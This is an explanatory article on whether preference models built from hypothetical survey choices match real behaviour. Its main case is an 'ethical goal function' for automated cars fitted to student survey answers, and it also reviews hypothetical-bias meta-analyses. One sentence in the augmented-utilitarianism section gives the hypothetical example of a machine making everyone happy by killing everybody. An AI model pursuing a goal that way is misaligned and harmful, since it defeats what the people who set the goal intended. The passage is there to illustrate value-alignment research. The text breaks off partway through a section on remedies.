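# Testing models of ethical preferences built from hypothetical choices against real behaviour

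## What does it mean to elicit a preference, and when is a choice hypothetical?

Preference elicitation is any procedure that infers what people value from their answers or choices. Economists use it to put a price on beach access or a shorter commute, and health researchers use it to forecast how many people will accept a vaccine. Engineers have begun to use it to try to give machines a ranking of outcomes that reflects what people care about. Much of this work relies on imagined choices, since real ones can be rare, or expensive or dangerous to arrange. All studies that do so leave some doubt about whether people would choose the same way if their choices had real consequences.

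In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people, most of them students on a Dutch campus, what an automated car should do when it cannot avoid harm. Each participant saw 24 tables, each with two outcomes set out in columns, and chose one outcome or neither. In one table, somebody suffers a minor injury and mild distress in both outcomes. In the first, that person has lived a full life and is a victim of outside factors, while the car commits a minor traffic infraction and does a lot of environmental damage. In the second, the person has lived only part of a life and bears no responsibility for the danger, while the car breaks the law severely but hardly harms the environment.

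The researchers used these answers to calculate a number for each feature. The numbers make up an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible outcomes so that a car can choose the one with the highest score. No car moved during the study and nobody was at risk. Gros and colleagues say that such choices may not match decisions under real-world pressure and that the formula might capture mental shortcuts. They also say that somebody has to check it against real behaviour or a realistic simulation.

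### Stated and revealed preferences

The students supplied stated preferences, which researchers infer from what people say they would choose. Revealed preferences come from choices with real consequences, such as purchases, journeys or vaccinations. The economists Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train describe stated preferences as the result of "just asking". Economists still argue over using stated preferences, above all to value goods that no market trades, while marketing researchers use them routinely.

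Revealed preferences exist only for options that people can already take. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* makes this point about medicine, where regulators and insurers decide which tests patients can get. The same limit applies to the ethics of automated cars. Nobody has let ordinary people decide whom a car should endanger, so there is no record of what they chose.

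There are also several ways to ask people what they prefer. *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis*, a protocol for a review of patient surveys, sorts them into four groups. In the first three, people choose between options, rank them, or rate them on a scale. In the fourth, the researcher keeps making one option worse, for instance by shortening the life it offers, until the respondent no longer cares which of the two they get.

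Gros and colleagues used a choice-based method called a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly pick one of a few options that share the same attributes at varying levels. The method is useful because people often struggle with abstract questions such as how much legality matters. Instead, they choose whether to give up some legality to spare somebody some distress, and the researcher infers from their choices how much each attribute matters to them.

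### From choices to weights

Working backwards takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the multinomial logit model. It gives each option a value V, which is a weighted sum of the option's attributes:

V = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + …

The attribute weights are the unknowns. For two options, A and B, the model turns the values into a probability:

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

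The probability is one half when the two values are equal and gets closer to one the further V_A rises above V_B. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the answers people gave most probable.

In an invented case with two attributes, a broken traffic law has a weight of −1 and an injury has a weight of −2. Option A involves only the broken law and option B only the injury, so V_A = −1 and V_B = −2, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.73. About one choice in four is therefore B. The model accounts for these choices with a random component, which covers everything the attributes leave out, such as inattention, a misread table or considerations the researcher never listed.

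Now suppose a second group holds the same values but answers less consistently, perhaps because they are tired. Their choices are closer to random, so the fitted weights come out at, say, −0.5 and −1, and the probability of A falls to 0.62. In both groups one injury counts for as much as two broken laws. The second group's weights are half as large only because its answers are less consistent, so comparing the raw weights would wrongly suggest that it cares half as much about injuries.

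Choice modellers call this consistency "scale". It multiplies all the weights. As it approaches zero, every option becomes equally likely, and as it grows without limit, people always take the option with the higher value. The data cannot separate scale from the weights, because doubling the scale and halving every weight leaves each probability unchanged, so modellers usually set it to 1. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, warns that "not identifiable" is different from "not existing".

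Differences in scale make it harder to compare a survey with real life. Real choices are noisier than survey choices, so the weights estimated from them tend to be smaller even when people want the same things in both settings. Comparing ratios of weights solves this problem because the scale cancels out. Economists call such a ratio a marginal rate of substitution or, if one of the attributes is a price, a marginal willingness to pay. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed nearly sixty tests of choice experiments against something more realistic, and differences in scale were among the few findings on which the research fields broadly agreed. In one test, of doctors prescribing drugs for alcoholism, the weights from the survey and from actual prescriptions were the same once the analysts had allowed for scale.

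If a car always takes the highest-scoring option, its choice depends on the ratios between the weights but not on the overall scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged.

### How hypothetical is hypothetical?

Many economists have defined hypothetical bias as people saying they would pay more than they really do. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues define it more broadly, as the deviation in a pre-specified measure that arises because choices are made in a hypothetical setting rather than a more realistic one. They leave the direction open because it varies. Several studies of drivers, for instance, found that people valued saving time less in a survey than when the choice was real.

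Under this definition, a survey has a separate hypothetical bias for each measure and each benchmark. For example, it can be badly wrong about how many people will buy a product but right about which features they like.

Haghani and colleagues sort benchmarks into five classes of realism. They illustrate the classes with a driver's choice of route and count how often researchers have used each one as the realistic side of a comparison.

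| Class | Kind of data | Example | Tests that use it as the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Choice experiment without consequences | A driver picks between routes in an online survey | None: it is always the hypothetical side |
| II | Choice experiment with some real consequences | A driver sits through the delays in a simulator and pays real tolls | 39 |
| III | Choice experiment in the field | A driver makes trips that the researchers prescribe, in their own car | 7 |
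| IV | Field choices that people report, or know somebody is recording | A driver draws a route on a map or lets researchers fit a GPS device | 16 |
| V | Field choices that researchers observe without influencing them | Researchers reconstruct routes from a phone company's data | 7 |

When a paper reports that survey answers did or did not match "real" choices, the real choices usually belong to class II. In a typical food study, the researchers draw one of the participant's choices at random, and the participant has to buy that product. The participant therefore has more at stake than in a survey, but the task is still quite different from shopping in a supermarket.

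Class IV also has weaknesses. Fifer and colleagues (2014, also titled *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*) tracked 148 Sydney motorists by GPS for ten weeks and gave the same people a survey. This is a demanding benchmark, but the motorists had agreed to the tracking, and people may drive differently when they know they are being watched. Self-reports are weaker still, because people forget some of what they did and make what they do remember look better. A 2026 review of research on sustainable food, *Measurement and Modeling of Sustainable Food Choice and Purchasing Behavior*, found only four studies that compared questionnaire answers with behaviour of any kind, and two of those relied on people to recall what they had bought.

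The line between hypothetical and real choices is also blurred in surveys, because respondents who pay nothing may still believe that a government will act on their answers. Vossler and colleagues (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, modelled such surveys with game theory and then ran a field experiment with versions ranging from binding payments to no direct financial consequences. Their results suggest that people can answer truthfully without paying anything, provided they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. So two students who fill in the same questionnaire about automated cars may face different kinds of choice if only one believes the answers will affect how real vehicles are programmed.

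External validity, which is how far a study's results hold outside the study, is broader than hypothetical bias, although many papers treat them as the same thing. If Gros and colleagues could repeat their experiment with complete realism and got identical weights, hypothetical bias would be zero on that measure. The weights could still be wrong for Dutch pensioners or for students in another country, and they could go out of date. One of the tests in the review compared a choice experiment's predictions with actual market shares. The predictions were very accurate at first but gradually diverged from the market.

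### Averages, individuals and trade-offs

A model can predict real choices in at least three senses, and it can succeed in one but fail in another. It can correctly predict the average, such as the share of people who accept a vaccine. It can correctly predict which people will accept. Or it can recover the trade-offs, the rates at which people give up one attribute for another.

In *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues (2019) gave older Dutch people 16 choices between imaginary flu vaccines that differed in attributes such as effectiveness and side effects. Partway through, they asked one extra question that imitated the real-life decision and gave the same information as the national leaflet. In the group that saw two vaccines and an opt-out in each choice, 61.2% accepted the vaccine in the extra question. A plain logit model fitted to the other answers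 predicted 56.8%, just within the margin of error. The same model predicted individuals' answers correctly 51.5% of the time.

That poor score is the average probability the model gave to what each of the 418 respondents then did. A plain logit model has one set of weights for everybody, and everybody in the test faced the same vaccine, so the model gave each person the same 56.8% chance of accepting. It scored 0.568 for each of the 61.2% who accepted and 0.432 for each of the rest, which averages to 0.515. The model's prediction was fairly close to the overall acceptance rate, but it could not distinguish people who would accept from people who would not.

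Richer models did far better. When de Bekker-Grob and colleagues added information about each respondent, including attitudes to vaccination and whether the person had been vaccinated the year before, the figure rose to 81.7%. It reached 93.6% when they also estimated each person's general tendency to opt out. They checked these predictions against a survey answer, so this partly tests whether people answer consistently within one questionnaire. But the result seems to hold for real behaviour too. *Can Healthcare Choice Be Predicted Using Stated Preference Data?* compared predictions with what 377 people had actually done about vaccination, and a model of this richer kind correctly predicted the average and almost 90% of individual choices.

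A model's accuracy in predicting individuals' choices can depend on which choice they make. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that compared predictions with real health choices. The models correctly identified 89% of the people who took up a treatment or test, but only 52% of those who declined, with wide uncertainty around the second figure (32% to 72%).

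Lusk and Schroeder (2004), in *Are Choice Experiments Incentive Compatible?*, found the reverse of the vaccine case when they compared hypothetical choices between ribeye steaks with choices that had consequences. People in the hypothetical version were too ready to buy, so the model overstated how many steaks would sell and what people would pay for one. However, the extra amount they would pay for a better steak was generally not statistically different between the two versions. This fits the formula, because a model of shopping includes a constant for buying nothing. If that constant is wrong, every sales forecast is wrong too, but the ratios between the other weights can still be right. Haghani and colleagues found the same pattern in many studies across several fields. Still, failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing there is none.

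A good score on one test still can't substitute for a good score on another. The vaccine models became good at predicting individuals mainly by learning who tends to get vaccinated, so their accuracy is little evidence that they had the right trade-off between effectiveness and side effects. In health, at least, such trade-offs are also what researchers have checked least. None of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested whether they held up in reality. An ethical goal function depends on these trade-offs. A car that uses one needs a value for how much lawbreaking a child's distress is worth, rather than a prediction of how many students would tick the left-hand column.

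## How is an ethical goal function built from survey answers?

An ethical goal function is one kind of goal function, a term Gros (2024) uses for everything from the error measure that guides a neural network's training to the utility functions of economics. Gros wants automated cars to have an ethical goal function that people can read and amend. If a car has learned to drive purely from examples, engineers struggle to find and correct the cause of a bad decision, and its makers struggle to explain the decision in court. Reed Mobility (2024) describes a 2021 proposal to require self-driving systems to follow such functions.

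### Augmented utilitarianism

The framework for these functions comes from *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad, human-like abilities.) The paper starts with the known problem that a machine can achieve a goal in a way that horrifies the people who set it. For example, killing everybody technically achieves the goal of making all people happy, because nobody unhappy is left.

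Aliman and Kester trace part of the problem to scoring outcomes alone. Classical utilitarianism judges an action by the happiness it produces, so its formula has the form U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world afterwards. But people also care about how that state came about and who did what to whom. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), they therefore propose scoring the whole transition:

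U_x(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation before the action a, and x is the person judging (the "experiencer"). So the score can depend on the agent (the focus of virtue ethics), the action (the focus of deontology) and the outcome.

Aliman and Kester call the framework non-normative. It takes no position on what is right, and is meant to help a society work out what it should want a machine to do, given goals that the society has chosen. To get from individuals to a society, each person n spreads weights that add up to one across groups of measurable factors, C₁, C₂ and so on. The societal score adds everything up:

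U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

The function f lets a person specify, for instance, that the first bit of harm matters more than the next. People need to agree on the factors, how to add up the scores and how to check the result, but their weights can differ. Because moral views change, society would repeat the exercise at intervals, much as it holds elections.

Aliman and Kester note that people predict poorly how they will feel about a future situation, and suggest letting them experience it in virtual reality before they score it. The study that produced the first actual goal function for cars used written tables instead, and fitted one set of weights to all the answers.

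### Choosing six attributes

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) first listed ten candidate factors. They drew these from biomedical ethics, which has long dealt with questions such as who should get scarce medicine, and from dyadic morality, a psychological theory in which people judge an act by how far they see an agent harming a vulnerable victim.

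One hundred people on campus then rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5 in traffic scenarios that were either critical (life-or-death) or ordinary driving. Physical harm had the highest average rating in both, at 4.61 in critical scenarios and 3.91 in ordinary ones. People rated the law less relevant in critical scenarios than in ordinary ones (2.42 against 3.07), and did the same for damage to the car (2.01 against 3.80). These differences are one reason the later study treated critical and ordinary scenarios separately.

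Participants split almost evenly on whether the list was complete. The most common suggestion was to consider the car's surroundings and what a crash would do to them, so the researchers added environmental harm to it.

For the choice experiment, Gros and colleagues used environmental harm and five of the original attributes: physical harm, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and "fair innings" (whether the victim has had the chance to live a full life). They say people consistently ranked these five as the most relevant in earlier experiments.

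The ratings from the hundred participants don't quite support this. Perceived vulnerability, such as a disability that makes it harder to get out of the way, ranked third in both critical (3.55) and non-critical (3.27) scenarios, ahead of moral responsibility, fair innings and legality.

The new survey has no separate attribute for vulnerability, which makes the weight for children harder to interpret. In the attribute study, Gros and colleagues criticised the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, because it left open why people favour children. People might think that children deserve more years of life, or that children are less able to get out of the way. Researchers cannot separate these reasons using the new survey either.

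### The survey

Each attribute had four levels:

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | Minor injury | Severe injury | Death |
| Psychological damage | No distress | Low distress | Moderate distress | Severe trauma |
| Moral responsibility of the victim | Full (ran into the road) | Partial (distracted) | None (on a crosswalk) | Victim of external factors (pushed) |
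| Fair innings | Full life (80 or over) | Close to full (50–70) | Partial (20–49) | Minimal (child) |
| Legality of the car's action | Fully legal | Minor infraction (briefly using a bus lane) | Moderate infraction (speeding by 10–20 km/h in a residential area) | Severe violation (running a red light) |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High (large-scale destruction) |

Software generated 30 choice tasks, 12 critical and 18 non-critical, and each participant saw a random 24 of them. Both outcomes involved severe injury or death in a critical task, and a minor injury or none in a non-critical one. Gros and colleagues never paired a severe outcome with a minor one because physical harm had dominated choices in a ten-person pilot study, and they feared that people would simply avoid the worse injury and ignore everything else. Critical tasks used only the top two levels of psychological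 damage, since pilot participants found it implausible that a fatal accident would leave everyone calm.

The researchers removed two of the 89 participants based on an attention check and a task in which one outcome was better on every attribute. The other 87 gave 2,088 answers, 837 of them to critical tasks. Most participants were aged 18 to 24, and only 8% travelled mainly by private car. Gros and colleagues chose text because it was the clearest way to show six attributes at once. The format may matter, though, as Gros, Kester and colleagues found when they compared drawings with animations in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (2025).

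### Two models and a rule

Gros and colleagues fitted one multinomial logit model to the critical answers and another to the non-critical ones. They then joined the two with a rule. Given two possible outcomes, the car would proceed as follows:

1. It puts each outcome in a low-harm group (no injury or a minor one) or a high-harm group (severe injury or death).
2. If the outcomes are in different groups, it picks the one with low harm and ignores all other attributes.
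3. If both are in the low-harm group, it adds up the non-critical weights and picks the higher score.
4. If both are in the high-harm group, it does the same with the critical weights.

These are the published weights, in which a lower number makes an outcome less attractive:

| Attribute | Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Non-critical | 1.09 | −0.03 | – | – |
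| | Critical | – | – | 0.45 | −0.70 |
| Psychological damage | Non-critical | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.53 | −1.99 |
| | Critical | – | – | −0.99 | −1.54 |
| Moral responsibility | Non-critical | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.72 | −0.91 |
| | Critical | 0.00 | −1.40 | −1.89 | −1.47 |
| Fair innings | Non-critical | −0.48 | −0.29 | −0.63 | −0.80 |
| | Critical | 0.00 | −0.33 | −1.77 | −1.30 |
| Legality | Non-critical | 0.02 | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.99 |
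| | Critical | 0.00 | −1.71 | −1.24 | −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Non-critical | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| | Critical | 0.00 | 0.49 | −0.41 | −0.60 |

Suppose that in a non-critical case the car can obey the law and leave somebody with severe trauma (outcome A), or run a red light and leave that person calm (outcome B). Everything else is equal. Then:

V_A = −1.99 + 0.02 = −1.97

V_B = 0.02 − 0.99 = −0.97

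P(B) = exp(−0.97) / (exp(−0.97) + exp(−1.97)) = 0.73

The model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would prefer running the red light. This figure leaves out the rare choice of neither outcome and a small constant for the column in which an outcome appears. A car that follows the function would run the light every time, and would do the same if the predicted majority were only 51 to 49.

The weights also determine the choice in the example from the previous section, in which both outcomes involved a minor injury and mild distress. Without those shared harms, the first outcome (a minor infraction and a lot of environmental damage) scores −2.97, and the second (a severe violation and hardly any environmental damage) scores −2.68. The model gives the second a probability of about 57%, so the car would commit the severe violation. The second outcome scores higher because environmental harm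 favours it by 0.66, while legality counts against it by only 0.41.

Yet when the researchers asked which attributes a car should never consider, participants named environmental harm most often (23%), and only 9% said that a car should always consider it. Gros and colleagues point out a similar conflict over age, which participants often called ethically problematic but still used in their choices. The choices may reveal values that people hesitate to admit, or people may have considered environmental damage only because the table listed it.

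### How well does it predict?

Gros and colleagues tested their models with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the answers into five parts and predicted each part using models fitted to the other four. Excluding the 3.4% of answers in which people chose neither outcome, the models predicted an average of 63.8% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The five results ranged from 57.5% to 66.6%.

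The weights in the table above come from models with 23 and 25 parameters, many of which the data could barely separate. The researchers cut each model to about 14 parameters before the test, so this accuracy applies only to the smaller models.

Disagreement between people limits how well a single set of weights can predict their answers. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.29. If alpha was calculated by treating the answers as plain categories, two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer to a task a little over 60% of the time. They note that the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions is 0.67, but attribute the low figure to real differences in values. That is plausible, since people may reasonably weigh a child's trauma against a red light differently. Some of the disagreement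 could also come from people answering erratically.

The survey offers little help in separating the two. Gros and colleagues report that participants switched between the first and second option 56% of the time, and take this as a sign that they were responding to the content. But someone flipping a coin would also switch about half the time. Asking the same question twice would be a better check. The questionnaire did repeat a task, but the paper doesn't report how often people gave the same answer. Some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

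Cross-validation is also a fairly easy test here, because the researchers split the data by individual answer, so the models had been fitted to other people's answers to the same 30 tasks. Judging from alpha, simply predicting the most popular answer to each task, with no weights, would be right roughly 65% to 80% of the time, so the fitted models probably did no better than a list of popular answers. Unlike such a list, weights can be applied to combinations that nobody has judged yet, which a car would meet constantly. To test how well the weights predict judgements of new combinations, the researchers would have to hold back whole tasks and predict the answers to them.

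Gros and colleagues also cite rho-squared, a measure of fit. It was 0.43 for the critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical one, values they describe as strong. The published figures show that rho-squared here compares each model with one that gives all three options an equal chance, including the option of choosing neither. A model that reflected only how rarely people choose neither would have a rho-squared of about 0.25.

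### Problems with the weights

The goal function's first rule is to prefer the outcome with less physical harm. The main survey could not test this rule because no task paired a low-harm outcome with a high-harm one, so the rule rests on the answers of the ten people in the pilot study. Every participant in the main survey agreed that a car should always take physical harm into account, but that is a weaker claim than saying physical harm should always determine the car's choice.

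Suppose a car can either stay within the law and severely injure an 80-year-old who ran into the road without looking, or run a red light, wreck its surroundings and give a child who was pushed into the road a minor injury and lasting trauma. Under the rule, the car should take the second option. Many people may agree with that, but nobody in the main survey had to choose between two such outcomes. Some participants said they would rather let somebody over 80 die than leave a child with lifelong post-traumatic stress disorder, so physical harm does not seem to outweigh everything else for everyone.

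The weight for severe injury is meaningful only relative to the weight for death, so its positive sign does not show that injury is desirable. Every outcome in a critical task involved either severe injury or death, so choices between the outcomes reveal only the difference between the two weights, which is 1.15 in favour of injury. Adding 10 to both weights would leave all those choices unchanged. For the other attributes, too, only differences between levels are meaningful. Gros and colleagues say that the first level of each attribute serves as a zero point, but in the non-critical model none of the first levels has a weight of zero.

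A more serious problem is that there were only twelve critical tasks, each giving one comparison between a first and a second outcome. The full critical model has to estimate 15 unknowns, made up of 14 differences between attribute levels and any general preference for the first or second column. Twelve comparisons cannot determine them all. The missing information can only come from people who chose neither outcome, and they were rare.

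This helps explain why so many of the estimated weights were strongly correlated. In the critical model, 13 pairs had correlations stronger than 0.8, and in the non-critical model 30 did. A correlation between two estimated weights mainly shows how hard it is to separate their effects in the data, which depends heavily on which levels appeared together in the tasks. Gros and colleagues, however, partly interpret such correlations as moral connections in people's minds, for instance between trauma and responsibility.

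Comparing the two models raises the problem of scale from the previous section. The weight for harming somebody with no responsibility for the danger is −1.89 in critical cases and −0.72 in non-critical ones. Gros and colleagues conclude that blame matters more when lives are at stake. However, people may have answered the critical tasks more consistently, which would make all the critical weights larger, and the researchers did not correct for this.

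The ratio of the effect of victim responsibility to the effect of lawbreaking gives a rough check on the researchers' conclusion. In critical cases, changing the victim from fully responsible to not responsible lowers an outcome's score by 1.89 points, and changing the action from legal to a severe violation lowers it by 1.87. In non-critical cases the figures are 0.49 and 1.01. Responsibility therefore counts for about as much as severe lawbreaking in critical cases and about half as much in the others, which supports the conclusion. But if the victim was pushed, the ratio barely differs between critical and non-critical cases (0.79 against 0.67). The published standard errors are too large for either result to be firm.

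### The case for a proof of concept

Gros and colleagues wanted to show that researchers can turn people's moral choices into a formula, and they don't claim to have built a complete ethical engine for cars. They regard the simplicity of the models as an advantage, since anybody can look up how much a red light counts. A richer model, such as one that lets weights differ from person to person, would need more data, and with so few answers it might fit noise. The data are public, and other teams can repeat the method in countries with different laws and customs. Gros's dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), likewise presents the function as a demonstration of feasibility.

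The researchers also defend combining the answers of people who disagree. Democracies make decisions despite lasting disagreement about values, and the researchers argue that a car's designers can do the same if they make the disagreement visible. They suggest looking for groups of like-minded people and giving each group its own function. Somebody would then have to decide which group's function the car follows, and the researchers leave that question open.

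They also warn about hypothetical choices and mental shortcuts, and think shortcuts are especially likely when choices are too complex. Each task in their survey had 12 entries to compare, and each person did 24 tasks. As a next step, they propose showing people the car's decisions in simulations, along with the reasons for them, and asking whether people agree. That would test whether people accept the decisions, not whether they would make the same ones themselves.

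The study shows reasonably well that the approach is feasible. People's choices were regular enough for a short formula to predict them better than guessing, even though the formula ignored all differences between people. But in their conclusion, Gros and colleagues also claim "strong predictive accuracy" and say that the attributes capture real ethical reasoning. The individual weights are too uncertain to support these stronger claims. In critical cases, for instance, a minor infraction, such as briefly crossing into a bus lane, has a weight of −1.71, while a moderate one, such as speeding through a residential area, has a weight of −1.24, so a car using these weights would choose the speeding, all else being equal.

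## How far do survey choices differ from real purchases, journeys and votes?

Nobody has compared an ethical goal function with what people do when the harm is real, but economists have compared survey answers with real payments since the 1970s. They typically ask one group what it would pay for something, such as a pint of strawberries or a hunting permit, and have another group (or the same people, later) actually pay for it. They then divide the average amount stated by the average amount paid. A ratio of 1 means the survey was accurate, and a ratio of 2 means people said they would pay twice as much as they did.

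### Why the estimates run from 21% to threefold

In a 2001 meta-analysis pooling 29 experimental studies, the economists List and Gallet concluded that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about three. Four years later, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of only 1.35 across 83 comparisons.

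The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the mean ratio in the second data set was 2.60. A few studies with very large ratios, the largest above 25, raised the mean but barely affected the median. Suppose nine studies find a ratio of 1.3 and a tenth finds 15. The median is 1.3 and the mean is 2.67, although no study found a ratio close to 2.67.

Murphy and colleagues also chose their studies more strictly than List and Gallet, who had included studies of the compensation people would accept for giving something up, and studies that used one method for the hypothetical question and another for the real one. Two of List and Gallet's ratios came from a single study with both features, and were at least 17 times the average of the other compensation ratios. A drawback of the stricter rules is that they excluded 13 studies that reported only how many people said yes at a given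 price.

Later meta-analyses are larger. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled 132 studies. People in those studies said they would spend almost twice what they actually spent, according to an Ohio State University summary, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed 87 studies with a model that allows for similarities between results from the same study. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) left out public goods such as wildlife protection and found by far the smallest gap.

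| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 58, from 29 studies | About 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83, from 28 studies | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 908, from 132 studies | Almost 2 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462, from 87 studies | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115, from 77 studies | 1.21 | – |

The mean of 2.11 combines 171 comparisons in which researchers had already tried to correct the bias, where the mean ratio was 1.42, and 291 in which they had not, where it was 2.52. Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure may be low partly because they used a measure that researchers normally average on a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of extreme studies. The restriction to consumer goods may explain less than one would expect, since Atozou and colleagues found almost the same median for private goods (1.41) as for public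 ones (1.39).

The gap also seems to grow with the sum involved. The simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted predicts that the ratio of stated to real payments is 1.84 when people say they would pay about $7, and 2.59 when they say about $27. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger gap for more expensive products. Some of the increase in Murphy and colleagues' model could be a statistical artefact, because a survey average that is too high by chance raises both the stated sum and the ratio.

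The meta-analyses differ on almost every other factor that might affect the size of the gap, including two features of the automated-car survey, the first of which is its format. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, and Penn and Hu found less bias in choice experiments. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that methods that infer a price from choices between products overstated it by about ten percentage points more than asking people directly. These categories don't match exactly, because Murphy and colleagues also counted a yes or no to a single price as a choice. Even so, researchers can't assume that a choice experiment is the less biased format.

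The car survey also relied on students. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, but all the studies that used students took place in laboratories, so they could not tell whether the students or the setting caused it. In the much larger set of studies that Crane describes, students were no less reliable than other people.

A goal function for cars contains no prices, so dividing by 1.21 or 2 cannot correct it. It is more useful to know which kinds of survey choice differ from real behaviour, and in which direction.

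### Travel time and good causes

Surveys about travel tend to err in the opposite direction. *Valuing Time and Reliability* (Brownstone and Small, 2005) compared evaluations of two projects in southern California that let commuters pay a toll for a faster journey. Drivers' actual choices implied that they valued an hour saved on the morning commute at $20 to $40, while their answers to hypothetical questions implied less than half as much. A planner who relied on the survey would undervalue projects to reduce congestion.

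One possible reason for the difference is that people answer surveys strategically. Haghani and colleagues note that people who oppose new toll roads may pick the toll-free route in a survey, hoping to influence the decision. Similarly, if a survey included a car's passengers, somebody who expects to own an automated car might give answers that protect them.

The gap between hypothetical and real choices also depends on the moral content of the choice. The first part of the review by Haghani and colleagues describes two experiments by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, one on contributing to a wildlife campaign and one on a voucher. In each, some participants made hypothetical choices and others chose with real money. Those choosing hypothetically significantly overstated the value of the wildlife campaign but not of the voucher. Taylor and colleagues found a similar contrast between planting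 trees in public spaces and a private good.

Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and that a survey lets them do so for free. They suggest that real donations in an experiment may be inflated too, because people give partly to get the same feeling. Real donations can therefore be a biased benchmark for testing survey answers about moral choices.

All the choices in the car survey are moral, so it is more like the wildlife campaign than the voucher. But the direction of any bias is harder to guess. A donor who wants to look generous gives more, whereas a respondent who wants to look good might spare the child, obey the law or refuse to take age into account, which can lead to different choices.

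### When paid and unpaid choices agree

Several of the environmental experiments that Haghani and colleagues reviewed found no significant difference between choices made with and without money at stake. Health studies often found very little bias, while studies of shopping and transport usually found significant bias.

Some of the best evidence that hypothetical and real choices agree concerns patience. Economists measure it by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2023), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, gave this task to 2,043 people in Spain, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. Some were paid according to their choices, some had a one-in-ten chance of payment and some made hypothetical choices. The results were mostly the same across the three groups, and the sample was large enough to rule out differences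 above 0.18 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

The evidence on risk is less uniform. Some experiments find that people make similar choices whether gambles are paid or hypothetical, but in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury found that this depended on the stakes. People became more cautious as the real prizes grew, but their choices hardly changed when imaginary prizes grew by the same amount. Similar choices over small sums are therefore weak evidence that hypothetical choices match real ones when somebody could die.

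### Votes and job applications

Outside the market, the most encouraging comparison comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, education, country of origin and other attributes. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used the referendum results as a benchmark to test several survey designs, which presented imaginary applicants with the same attributes to a sample of the Swiss population.

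The surveys closely reproduced the attributes' effects on real votes. The most accurate design showed two applicants side by side in a table, much like the two outcomes in the car survey. On average, its estimate of an attribute's effect on support for an applicant was within about two percentage points of the effect in the referendums.

Surveys of employers have been much worse at predicting behaviour. In *Walking the Talk?*, Pager and Quillian (2005) sent testers to apply for jobs and later surveyed the same employers. Employers who said they were more likely to hire somebody with a criminal record were no more likely to do so in practice. The survey also showed no difference in how employers treated black and white applicants with a record, while their responses to the testers showed a large one.

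For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers and recorded the replies. Eight weeks later, they showed the same employers nearly identical profiles in a survey. The survey results did not match the replies well, even after the researchers filtered out respondents who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort.

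The Swiss referendums closely resembled the survey, which may explain the difference. Voters judged a written profile in private and answered yes or no, which is almost what the survey asked people to do. An employer reads a real application among many others, with a vacancy to fill and colleagues to consult. The car survey has a format similar to the successful Swiss design, but a driver about to hit somebody does not choose between options written in a table.

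### Remedies and how well they work

Researchers have developed at least ten ways to reduce hypothetical bias. The best tests have three groups: one takes the ordinary survey, one takes it with the remedy, and one makes choices with real consequences. Many researchers leave out the third group, assume that people overstate what they would pay, and count any drop in the stated value as an improvement. Haghani and colleagues found that the research is split almost equally between studies with the third group and studies without it. Without that group, researchers can't tell whether a remedy that changes nothing has failed or whether there was no bias to remove.

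**Cheap talk** is the most common remedy in choice experiments. Before the questions, a script warns people that survey respondents often overstate what they would pay, and asks them to choose as if they were in a shop. Some scripts mention a product that 80% of people said they would buy but only 43% bought.

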